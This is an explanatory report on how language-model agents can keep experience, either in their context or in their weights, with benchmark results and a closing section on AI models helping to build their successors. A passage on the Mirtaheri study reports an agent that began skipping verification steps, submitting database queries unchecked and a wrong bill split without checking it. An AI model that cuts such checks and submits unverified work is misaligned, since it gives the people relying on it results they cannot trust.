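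Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, trace the discovery of catastrophic forgetting to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Forgetting persists in larger networks. In one study that Hou and colleagues review, models ranged from 1 to 7 billion weights, and the larger ones forgot more. Some of the measured loss may be recoverable, because another study they review found that part of the decline came from models no longer responding to a task in the right way, even though they kept the underlying knowledge.

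### What a model in use has to learn from

Developers train models on enormous, varied collections of text, but a model in use may have to learn from a single event like Monday's crash. Lin and colleagues point out that training on so little data, such as a preference a user mentions in one message, is more likely to damage the model's general abilities. The examples are all alike, so every training step pushes the weights in a similar direction.

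The log also doesn't mark which of its contents were right. A crash is clearly a failure, but a user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. If an agent trains on everything it did, it will also learn its mistakes. Experiments usually avoid this problem by supplying the answers. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) acknowledges that its method needs questions and answers for every passage the model learns. The paper suggests that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, but a model that misreads the passage would also write a faulty test.

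Storing a fact doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model on Wikipedia articles about nine natural disasters from 2025, which were absent from its earlier training data. After being trained only to predict the text, the model answered 9% of direct questions fully correctly. It got 7% right on indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

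Giving each user a model that learns from their work alone would also be expensive. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB and needs two of Nvidia's H100 chips to hold it. At $3.85 an hour per chip, keeping one private copy ready would cost about $5,500 a month. Unlike private copies, a shared model spreads this cost over many users and lets the chips process many users' requests each time they read through the weights.

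### Replay and small adapters

Replay mixes old training examples into the new ones, like the examples of A that pull w₁ back. Hou and colleagues describe a study that continued training models with 405 million and 10 billion weights on large new collections of text. The researchers raised the learning rate again at the start and mixed in a small share of the original text. The models learned the new text, and their performance on the old text barely declined. The change was permanent, but it came from a developer's training run with plenty of data, not from an agent learning from its experience that day.

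Lin and colleagues object that replay becomes less practical as experience grows. Suppose an agent trains every night on that day's log and all the earlier ones. In a year it will process 66,795 logs, counting repeats, to learn from 365. It could instead replay a fixed number of old logs each night, but it would train on each one less and less often. The developer also has to preserve what the model learned in several stages of training, each with its own kind of data.

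Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the cost by leaving the original weights alone. For a matrix of weights W, it trains two thin matrices, P and Q, and the model uses

W + PQ

If W has 2,048 rows and columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. With 32 columns in P and 32 rows in Q, the adapter contains 131,072 numbers, about 3% as many. Users can share one copy of W and store only their own adapters. For the 70-billion-weight model, an adapter with 0.3% as many numbers as the model would take up about 0.4 GB, compared with 140 GB for the full model.

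The adapter lasts as long as someone keeps it, and removing it restores the original model. But while it is in place, PQ affects everything that passes through that part of the network, including work on old tasks. LoRA greatly reduces the resources needed for separate weights but doesn't prevent forgetting. Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts in sequence to a model with 1.3 billion weights. Its score on a different set of factual questions fell by 71% with LoRA and by 89% when they trained all the weights.

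### Changing a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues' method, sparse memory fine-tuning, cut that loss to 11%, and the model learned the facts at least as well. It resembles changing only w₂ in the two-weight example.

The model has a special memory layer, a table of one million slots that replaces the ordinary network in one of its 22 layers. For each token, the layer looks up the slots that match best and blends their contents. Before each training step, the method gives every slot a score:

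(share of this batch's lookups) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

Here N is the number of batches in a sample of general text (1,000 in the experiment), and n is how many of them use the slot. If all 1,000 use it, the logarithm is zero, so the slot scores zero however often the model uses it for the new fact. If only nine use it, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training then changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots, so the slots the model needs for grammar and common knowledge mostly stay as they were.

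The update is lasting, and the model received facts one at a time, as it might in use. The researchers filled each batch with rewordings of one fact to get enough examples. In a second test, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia excerpts, one at a time, and again forgot much less than with the other methods.

The percentages make the difference look larger than it is in absolute terms, because the ordinary model's score on the old questions seems to have been only about 0.14 out of 1 at the start. Lin and colleagues used whichever training algorithm worked best for each method. With a simpler algorithm, one LoRA setting kept a score of 0.09 on the old questions, but it learned the new facts less well (0.58, compared with over 0.7 for sparse memory fine-tuning).

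A developer normally has to build the memory layer into the model before its main training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models that have already been trained, and reports fast learning with little forgetting. In both studies, the models learned facts, which an agent could also look up in a file. The approach has yet to be tested on skills such as debugging.

### Models that write their own training material

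The wording of a fact affects how well a model learns it, so Zweiger and colleagues trained a model to do the rewording. In their system, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. The system trains a LoRA adapter on the self-edit, then tests the adapted model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. It repeats this for several self-edits of the same passage and trains the model to write more like the one that led to the most correct answers.

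Qwen2.5-7B could answer 32.7% of the questions before it had read anything. Training on the passage raised this only to 33.5%. Adding implications of the passage to the training text raised it to 39.7%, and after two rounds of practice at writing self-edits, the model reached 47.0%. This was slightly higher than the 46.3% it reached with implications written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. When the model learned 200 passages in one training run, it answered 43.8% of the questions about them.

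SEAL can also choose training settings. For visual puzzles with a few worked examples, a model with 1 billion weights decided how to vary the examples and how fast to learn from them. Its choices led to the right answer in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had practised choosing. Each resulting adapter served only one puzzle. The researchers tested only eight puzzles, selected because a setup designed by people could solve all of them.

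Updates from self-edits can last, but SEAL has no mechanism to protect earlier knowledge. In a test with eight passages, the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as it learned new ones. Practice is also slow because the system has to train and test a copy of the model to judge each self-edit, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of practice with 50 passages took about six hours on two H100 chips.

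In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for forgetting and extended the series to 100 passages. Their 7-billion-weight model, also from the Qwen2.5 family, reads each passage and chooses which layers to change, up to ten of its 28. During practice, the system tries ten choices, scores each by how well the model then answers questions about the new passage, minus any decline on earlier passages, and keeps the best. It later trains the model to prefer the choices that scored well. A model trained with SEAL wrote the implications for each passage.

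| Method | Correct just after each passage (%) | Correct after all 100 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| One training run on all 100 together | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| SEAL, one passage after another | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| Model chooses layers, no penalty for forgetting | 34.3 | 14.6 |
| Model chooses layers, with the penalty | 35.4 | 20.5 |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8 | 20.1 |

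The penalty helped, and the new method retained far more than SEAL. But by the end of the series, even the best sequential method answered fewer questions correctly than the model that had never trained on the passages. The model already knew some of the answers, and a hundred updates destroyed more knowledge than they added. Always changing the last ten layers preserved almost as much knowledge as letting the model choose which layers to change, so its choices mainly helped it learn each new passage.

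The single training run lowered the score even though it involved no sequence of updates. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned the statements but couldn't retrieve them to answer questions, as with the reversed facts in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

The same method can work without prepared questions. In a test on long documents, the system scored each update by how much more probable it made the new text, minus any loss on earlier text. The model read each document in pieces of 2,048 tokens, then answered a question without seeing the document again. On 20 documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, it answered 37.0% correctly, compared with 29.5% for a model that had never read them and 23.0% after ordinary training on one piece after another. This only partly solves the lack of a signal, because the score doesn't measure whether the text is true.

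### Using the model as its own teacher

Shenfeld and colleagues reduced forgetting by changing what the model imitates. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce an expert's answer word for word, even if the model would have expressed the same solution differently. Many of the resulting changes have nothing to do with the new skill. Self-distillation instead trains the model on its own answers:

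1. The model answers a question without help.
2. A second copy of the model sees the same question together with an expert's answer. At each point in the first copy's answer, it calculates how probable each possible next token is.
3. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards those of the second.

The second copy has extra information in its context, and training transfers this advantage to the weights. When that context includes an expert's answer, the second copy also writes more like the original model than a model fine-tuned on the expert's text does. On one task, its probabilities differed from the original model's by 0.68 on a standard measure, compared with 1.26 for the fine-tuned model.

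Shenfeld and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B three skills separately and measured its average score on six older benchmarks, which was 65.5% at the start:

| New skill | Before (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Self-distillation (%) | Old benchmarks after ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Old benchmarks after self-distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
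| Using software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

The averages do not show every loss. After the chemistry training, the model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3% to 66.8%, though ordinary fine-tuning lowered it much further, to 35.3%. When one model learned all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones. These changes are permanent. Learning three skills in a row is a harder test than learning one, but it is still a short series.

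Self-distillation also made new facts more usable. The model answered 89% of direct questions about natural disasters fully correctly, and 98% of indirect ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers reached 80% on both, while the original model scored 91% and 100% with the right article in its context. The self-distilled model's scores are much better than the earlier results with reversed facts would suggest, but they took a lot of preparation, with GPT-5 writing questions and answers that contained about five times as much text as the articles. When the second copy received only the article, without the answer, accuracy on direct questions fell to 75%.

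How well the method works depends on how well the model learns from its context. On the chemistry questions, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but about four points higher with 7 billion weights and seven points higher with 14 billion. This is encouraging for much larger models, though Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test any. Training takes about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

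To learn from Monday's crash in this way, an agent would need an example of what it should have done. The log contains the crash but no expert's answer. The agent could write an example after finding a batch size that worked, but it would then have to judge for itself whether the example was good.

### Learning while reading

A model can avoid lasting damage by changing its weights only temporarily. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model trains on a text while reading it, predicting each next token and adjusting some of its weights according to the error. Earlier training finds starting weights from which these adjustments work well.

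Like recurrent layers, the method stores what it has read in a fixed amount of space. At 128,000 tokens, it was 2.7 times faster than full attention. In tests with 3-billion-weight models, it also predicted text slightly better than full attention, and it remained better as the texts got longer.

Zweiger and colleagues note that test-time training adapts the weights to the current input only temporarily. The model starts the next text from its original weights, so it accumulates neither damage nor knowledge from one text to the next. In the update rule, θ changes during the session, but θₙ₊₁ still equals θₙ. An agent that read Monday's log this way would have to read it again on Tuesday. Its developer could save the changed weights, but would then face the same forgetting problem as with any other lasting update.

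### Google's sleep framework

In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented a way to move knowledge from temporary memory into lasting weights. It comes from *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), whose first version appeared in September 2025. The method alternates between "wake" periods, when the model takes in new text, and "sleep" periods, when it takes in little or none.

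The model has a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates, for example every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. A fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned. Before that happens, the model sleeps:

1. The system calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small group of new weights to the next slower block.
3. It trains only these new weights, so that the model with the update behaves like the model without it. The model generates the training text itself.
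4. It applies the update and clears the small groups that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

The transfer doesn't overwrite the older weights in the slower block because they stay fixed. But the model needs more weights after each sleep. In practice, the developer reserves these in advance and switches them on when needed, so the reserve will eventually run out.

A second stage, "dreaming", is a modified version of SEAL. The model writes practice examples about recent material, sometimes drawing on unrelated parts of its knowledge to make them more varied. The system keeps the examples likely to have the most effect, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. It then rewards the model for examples that made a copy better. (Anthropic's feature of the same name works on an agent's stored memories instead.)

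Behrouz and colleagues tested the framework on models with 1 to 8 billion weights. In the test closest to continual learning, a model learned to translate from Manchu and then from Kalamang, two languages not in its training data. With three levels of consolidation, it translated both almost as well as when it had learned each alone. A model that relied on its context lost most of what it had gained, and ordinary fine-tuning severely impaired translation from at least one of the languages. This is a good result, but two languages are far fewer than the hundred passages on which SEAL failed.

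On 200 passages learned together, the full method answered 46.2% of questions, compared with 43.2% for SEAL. Without dreaming, it answered 36.2%, so most of the gain over the untrained model's 31.9% came from the practice examples. On the visual puzzles, it succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 72.5% for SEAL. If the researchers followed SEAL's procedure of five attempts at each of eight puzzles, the difference is three attempts out of 40. The consolidation stage also raised an 8-billion-weight model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.6% for an existing form of self-distillation.

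The two stages are separate because repeated self-training is known to cause problems. Behrouz and colleagues cite a study in which self-distillation on mathematics made models express less uncertainty and lowered their scores on unfamiliar problems by up to 40%. Consolidating new knowledge before further self-training should reduce this risk, but a convincing test would need many more cycles of waking and sleeping.

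### A product that learns from its users

Cursor, a programming tool, shows that a company can update a model from everyday use if it chooses the task carefully. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit. In September 2025, the company said it trained the model behind Tab on whether users accepted or rejected its suggestions. It released a version, collected users' reactions and trained the next one, in a cycle that took one and a half to two hours. It reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

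Cursor's Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, which provided plenty of examples. Users quickly accepted or rejected each suggestion, and they all shared one set of weights. An agent working on one company's training script has none of these advantages. Cursor's method teaches the model what programmers in general tend to accept, but a single user's crash would hardly affect it. Each version also stays frozen until the next one replaces it, so the method is closer to very frequent retraining than to learning during use.

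## Is experience better kept in the context or in the weights?

Current evidence suggests that experience that helps with more work in the same setting is better kept in the context, while skill at unfamiliar tasks is better trained into the weights. Most of this evidence comes from two studies from November 2026, which let the same small model learn either way. Their results seem to conflict. In one, keeping past attempts in the context helped far more than training on them. In the other, notes barely helped with new tasks, while training helped a lot.

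### Repeated work in one environment

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, on 109 tasks in four environments. The agent had to fix 22 bugs in the Python library xarray, complete 21 file-management tasks in AppWorld, take 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repair 44 faulty queries to one financial database.

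The agent made 16 parallel attempts at each task. The researchers scored these attempts before the agent learned from them and moved on to the next task, so the score depends on what the agent had learned from earlier tasks in the same environment. The agent never saw an expert's answer or a stronger model's work.

The agent learned through the context by rereading complete earlier attempts and their results, up to a token limit, which is similar to the plain history that did best in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark. It learned through the weights by training a LoRA adapter with either reinforcement learning or self-distillation. Reinforcement learning made the better of the 16 attempts more likely. Self-distillation moved the model towards a copy of itself that had been given a successful attempt or, if there was none, the feedback.

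| What the agent used | xarray (%) | AppWorld (%) | Laboratory (%) | Database (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier experience | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Past attempts in context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Past attempts and reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

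The researchers tried four rules for choosing which attempts to keep, and the last two rows use the best one, which kept only successful attempts and stopped adding them once the space was full. They chose this rule using the same tasks they scored it on, which slightly inflates the result, but even the worst rule reached 43.5% without any training. On xarray, keeping failed attempts as well worked slightly better, perhaps because the agent had few successes there and a failed attempt still shows where the code is.

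Most of what reinforcement learning contributed was already available from the context. It added 8.2 points on its own but only 2.2 on top of the best context rule. The 2.2-point gain could partly be chance, though reinforcement learning raised the mean under all four rules, by up to 6.3 points.

Self-distillation did badly here without the expert answers that Shenfeld and colleagues had supplied.

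Training alone did as well as context only in the database environment. That environment had twice as many tasks as the others, so training may need more tasks to match context. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, on following adversarial instructions, in which weight updates beat learning in context.

### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

The agent looked things up less when its context contained past attempts. In AppWorld, it normally has to read the documentation for each function it wants to call, but it soon read almost none because the past attempts already contained working calls. It also searched the xarray code less and surveyed the laboratory less often. With reinforcement learning alone, the agent kept looking things up about as often as before.

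But the agent also began to skip steps that depended on the current task. On the database, it increasingly submitted a repaired query without running any query first. An agent that knows a database's layout doesn't need to look up the tables again, but it can't tell from the layout whether a new query returns the right rows. The agent submitted more correct answers and more wrong answers than before.

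One AppWorld task was to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. With past attempts in its context, the agent in one run read the bill, found the three roommates, asked each for $31.25 instead of the correct $29.75, and submitted immediately. With reinforcement learning added, the agent calculated the share, sent the requests and read them back before submitting. All 16 attempts succeeded with the training, compared with 10 without it.

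Training probably helped because it scored attempts the agent made with its past attempts in its context. If skipping a check led to a wrong answer, that attempt scored worse than the others in its group, and training made the shortcut less likely. The agent continued to skip lookups it no longer needed, but on the database it gradually went back to running queries before submitting.

This explanation fits the records, but Mirtaheri and colleagues point out that they haven't shown that the extra checks caused the extra successes. An agent can also pass without a proper check. One agent, asked to find chocolate's melting point, repeatedly measured the pot's temperature and still chose the right box, because the choice depended only on whether the melting point was above −10 °C.

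### Puzzles that come back

In the xarray experiment, every new bug was in a library the agent had already worked on. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) also tested what happens when the agent meets something unfamiliar.

The tasks are ARC puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured cells into another. The agent sees a name for the puzzle and an input grid, and has to produce the output grid. It works through a stream of 200 input grids, eight for each of 25 rules. A rule can disappear for a long time before it returns, always with a new grid, so the agent can reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer.

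The agent has a budget of 16 points for feedback. It loses one point for each wrong answer and one for each worked example it requests, up to eight of each. If it fails, it loses all 16. An agent that requests two examples, makes one mistake and then succeeds loses 3 points, or 19% of its budget.

After the stream, the researchers freeze the system and give it two tests. One has new grids for the 25 rules it has met, and the other has 100 puzzles it hasn't met in the stream. On each test, the share saved is

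S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

where U is the average share of the budget the system uses, and U₀ is what the same system uses if its memory is wiped before every puzzle. A system that only remembers particular rules will save on the first test and not on the second.

The main learner was again Qwen3.5-9B, in a harness called prime-agent. The trained version had a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, as its teacher. At each point in Qwen's games, the teacher used a page of playing tips to write the reply it would have given. Qwen then learned to imitate these replies without seeing the tips.

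| What Qwen3.5-9B carried into the tests | Saved on familiar rules (%) | Saved on unseen puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The worked examples it had paid for, without a harness | 37 | −1 |
| Its own notes in the harness | −1 | −1 |
| Its own notes, with expert guidance on what to save | 3 | −1 |
| The teacher's notes, with expert guidance for both models | 34 | −5 |
| Every file the teacher had saved, always in the context | 64 | 2 |
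| Weights trained on the teacher's replies | 57 | 29 |

With every file in its context, the model did about as well on familiar rules as the trained version. This ruled out retrieval failures, but the model still showed no measurable gain on unseen puzzles. The teacher also wrote Qwen a letter meant to help as much as possible on future puzzles, but this didn't help on the unseen ones either.

The trained version solved about half of the unseen puzzles, but some of the 29% came from learning to use the harness. The untrained Qwen solved only 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles in the prime-agent harness, largely because it often failed to write a readable action there, but it solved 31 in a bare loop with no tools. The trained version used about 17% less of the budget than the untrained model did in the bare loop. Showing the untrained model the teacher's page of tips saved 9%, so the model learned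 more from training than the tips contained.

More variety in the training made the skill more general. When the model learned from two users with 25 rules each, the saving on unseen puzzles rose to 40%. With four users it was 39%, but it reached 46% when Lenton and colleagues trained the model afresh on all the games together. They found no measurable forgetting, which is expected because each round of training included every earlier game. Training for one user cost $1,182 in rented computing and $71 for the teacher's replies.

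### A rule that seldom came back

The harness sometimes failed to return a rule that the model had found and saved. GLM-5.3 Flash, playing for itself in prime-agent, wrote 106 memories, including a rule for each of the 25 puzzles. But the harness listed at most six entries at the start of each session, and it selected them without information about which puzzle was coming. Puzzles with a stored rule came back 154 times, and the list included the puzzle's rule only 40 of those times.

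On those 40 returns, the model solved every puzzle and used 10.6% of its budget. On the other 114, it used 23.7%, almost as much as a version with no memory (24.7%). If the rules had been equally useful every time, showing them on all 154 returns would have cut average budget use from about 20% to 11%. The model could also search or read the store itself, but it did so on only 43 returns.

The researchers ran three harnesses with GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model, and each lost the lessons at a different point:

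- In prime-agent, an entry lasts beyond the session only if the model marks it as global, and GPT-6 Luna never did.
- In Hermes-Agent, saved skills came back reliably but mostly contained general advice, which didn't make returning puzzles cheaper.
- In OpenClaw, a memory becomes permanent only after the agent has searched for it repeatedly, and no memory ever qualified.

At the highest reasoning effort tested, none of the three harnesses saved a measurable amount on familiar rules. Asking them to save notes generously clearly helped prime-agent, but the smaller gains of the other two could have been due to chance. When asked, OpenClaw wrote dozens of notes but almost never opened the one it needed.

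Detailed instructions worked much better. The researchers told each agent to write a program for every puzzle, check it against the worked examples, store it in a named folder and look there first when the puzzle returned. With this guidance, the three harnesses saved 62% to 72% on familiar rules with GPT-6 Luna, and prime-agent saved 74% with GLM. The harnesses could therefore store and return what the models needed, but the agents hadn't found a good procedure for using them on their own. The researchers improved the update rule U by supplying that procedure.

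Qwen didn't benefit from the guidance when it had to write its own programs. Even with the teacher's programs, it sometimes didn't open the right one, or opened it and still failed to solve the puzzle.

No version of the guidance led to a measurable saving on unseen puzzles, even though all the puzzles share basic operations such as moving an object or filling an area. Lenton and colleagues told GLM to build a library of small, reusable functions. It wrote 75 functions, but 21 of its 25 stored programs just called a single function that contained the whole solution. When the researchers gave it 131 suitable functions instead, it seldom used them and saved nothing. However, GLM's ordinary notes saved about 8% on unseen puzzles over three runs of the stream, so notes may sometimes carry over.

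### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies use "new task" in different senses. A new xarray bug is in the same library as the earlier ones, so a record of where things are and how to run the tests still applies. A new ARC puzzle has a different rule, and knowing 25 other rules doesn't reveal it, so the solver has to be better at working out rules in general. In the second study too, text in the context did as well as training when the rules were familiar and stored information applied.

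The two agents were also trained on very different material. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent learned only from its own attempts, and its form of reinforcement learning learns nothing from a task if all 16 attempts score the same. The trained puzzle-solver imitated 21,047 replies from a stronger model, including the reasoning. When Lenton and colleagues tried reinforcement learning from the outcomes of Qwen's own games, it stalled after a few early wins. A form of self-distillation made the model worse.

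The comparison between notes and weights also uses unequal amounts of material. The teacher's replies came to 21.3 million tokens, about 240 times as much as the 89,000 tokens of saved files, and far too much for Qwen's context window. Being able to train on more examples than a model can reread is an advantage of weights, but the study doesn't establish that the same information is more useful in the weights than in the context. A fairer test would put as many of the teacher's best replies as fit into the context of one copy of the model and train a second copy on only those replies.

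Both studies also rely mainly on a model with 9 billion weights. A larger model should make better use of its context, as GLM did with the expert guidance, and it may have less to gain from training, since GLM already solved more than 90% of the unseen puzzles with its memory wiped. The reliance on a teacher matters even more for self-improvement, because a developer's best model has no stronger model to imitate. Such a model would need a way to produce examples better than its usual work, and neither study found one that taught a general skill.

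### New domains and changing facts

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B and separates two problems an agent might face. The agent may have to learn a new kind of work without forgetting how to do the old, or revise something it knows because the world has changed.

The model learned three new kinds of work in sequence, first using software tools, then answering financial questions, then answering biology questions. One method, GEPA, keeps the weights fixed and repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions. It improved the financial score by nearly 40%, but almost all of that gain disappeared when it rewrote the instructions for biology. A form of self-distillation learned more slowly but was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting level.

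The results differed for facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. GEPA learned more of the changed facts than the other methods, scoring 0.24 out of 1 in the last month, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation did worse. It pulled the model towards its earlier answers, which made the changes harder to learn, and its score on unchanged facts still fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning improved modestly on the changed facts without a comparable loss on the unchanged ones.

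The same bias towards earlier answers helped when the evidence was noisy. In another test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether each share price would rise in the following 30 days. After self-distillation, its accuracy on later years increased from around 50% to about 62%, though by then few later years were left to test. Reinforcement learning made the predictions worse, probably because a lucky guess earned the same reward as a good one.

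The paper concludes that prompt-based methods are insufficient in most of these settings. That conclusion seems too broad if it is meant to cover every way of keeping experience outside the weights. Both prompt methods it tested, GEPA and ACE, compress everything into a single set of instructions or playbook, and ACE also did poorly on Continual Learning Bench. The study didn't test a plain record of past work or a searchable store in which an agent could correct one fact without changing the others.

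When the agent's own actions changed the situation, both notes and training helped. The agent worked in a copy of Gmail on chains of steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. On three-step chains, a playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success rate from zero to 40.0%. The gain from training again depended on a teacher, and the trained model succeeded on only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

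### Can the model reason with what it kept?

*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests whether a model can use new information as well as repeat it. The information comes from news events, changes to open-source software and users' changing personal histories. Some questions only require the model to repeat the new information, while others require it to drop an outdated belief, work out an indirect reference or combine several facts. The hardest to prepare for are probably questions that depend on a new fact without mentioning it, such as a request for code that uses a recently changed function. The benchmark also tests whether a model recognises what it doesn't know. Both retrieval and training failed in systematic ways.

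*Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) found that even the best models given only further training on text about updated facts answered fewer than 2% of the questions that required reasoning with those facts. Newer methods do better. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes facts in a separate memory component of the model, which largely preserves its answers to unrelated questions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, which can bring up the next changed fact at each step, the method was nearly three times as accurate as its best competitor on questions that combined up to four facts.

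Further training can also slightly improve a model's answers about events that happen after its training text was written. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained six small models on successive periods of web text, and five of them got better at answering questions about later events. The average gain was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. The text couldn't contain those events, so the gain must have come from more current background knowledge.

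When facts are kept in the context, the difficulty is finding the right ones. In a very small test, *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) asked a model 19 questions that each required two facts about drugs. For example, the model had to identify a drug by its targets and then give its potency. It got 6 questions right with all 500 facts in its context, and 15 right when the system retrieved only the facts it needed.

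The last two rows of the table are tentative, because they rest on a small test and on one noisy set of predictions.

| Kind of experience | Where to keep it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How a particular codebase, app or laboratory works | In the context | Mirtaheri and colleagues: 49.4% success, against 37.0% with training |
| The solution to a task that will return | In a file that the harness loads when the task returns | Lenton and colleagues: 64% saved with every file in context, 57% with training |
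| When to check an answer | In the weights, trained with past attempts in the context | Mirtaheri and colleagues: training restored checks that the agent had begun to skip |
| General skill at unfamiliar tasks | In the weights, if a stronger teacher is available | Lenton and colleagues: 29% saved with training, 2% with every file in context |
| Individual new facts | In a searchable store | *Facts as First Class Objects*: 15 of 19 right with retrieval, 6 with all facts in context |
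| A faint pattern across years of noisy data | In the weights, through self-distillation | *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*: about 62% accuracy on later years, from around 50% |

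## Do successive training runs make up for the limits?

Developers use current models to help build the next ones. A line of models can therefore accumulate knowledge even though each one is frozen while in use.

In this loop, frozen models write code, run experiments and produce training examples, and people and agents select what to keep. The developer then trains a new model with the better code and data, and releases it with its weights fixed. In the update rule, θ changes once per release, and U is the work of a whole company.

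### What models contribute to their successors

Code is the best-documented contribution. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) of METR, which tests AI capabilities, estimates that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

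Agents also run much of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday by mid-August 2026. Experiments per researcher reached a record that month, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown.

Some of this work reduces the compute needed for training, as AlphaEvolve did at Google. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up the same code, which trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

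Research results don't always carry over to the next model. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find a way for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week closing 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But their method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

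There is less evidence about training data. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an OpenAI researcher says the company's current models help train later ones. People were still supplying a great deal of the data in late 2025. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes an industry of companies that build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or Excel. It also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who says developers spend billions of dollars on experts to write questions and model answers.

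People still do most of the selecting. At OpenAI, they set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide which systems to scale up. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning, and over half of their successes on four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Checking code is more automated. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads every proposed code change, and the company calculates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

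### How long a discovery takes to reach the weights

Leading developers released a new model every two to three months in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, then GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra by October 2026. Anthropic's Opus line went from 4.5 in November 2025 to 5.5 by October 2026, with four versions in between.

A new version of a model may not know much more about recent events than the last one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting unseen text. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the outcomes of its attempts rather than on more text.

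The knowledge cutoff adds a further delay, which was two to three months for Claude Fable 5.1 and can be much longer for some subjects, as with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Suppose a developer releases a model every four months and closes its training data three months before each release. An agent discovers a better way to load data, and the developer adds the discovery to the next training set that is still open.

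| When the agent makes the discovery | Months until a released model has it in its weights |
|---|---|
| Just after a release | 4 |
| A month later, just before the data closes | 3 |
| A month later, just after the data closes | 7 |
| Average over all possible dates | 5 |

Another agent could use the discovery in its next session, perhaps minutes later, by reading a shared note. Releasing models more often, every two months, would cut the average delay only from five months to four, because the three months between the data cutoff and release would remain.

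The delay matters most when discoveries build on one another. If each step takes a week and the agent can use the result only after retraining, it completes three steps a year instead of the 52 it could complete with perfect notes. If each step takes five weeks, the agent always finishes just after the training data cutoff, so it completes one step every eight months, compared with ten a year using notes.

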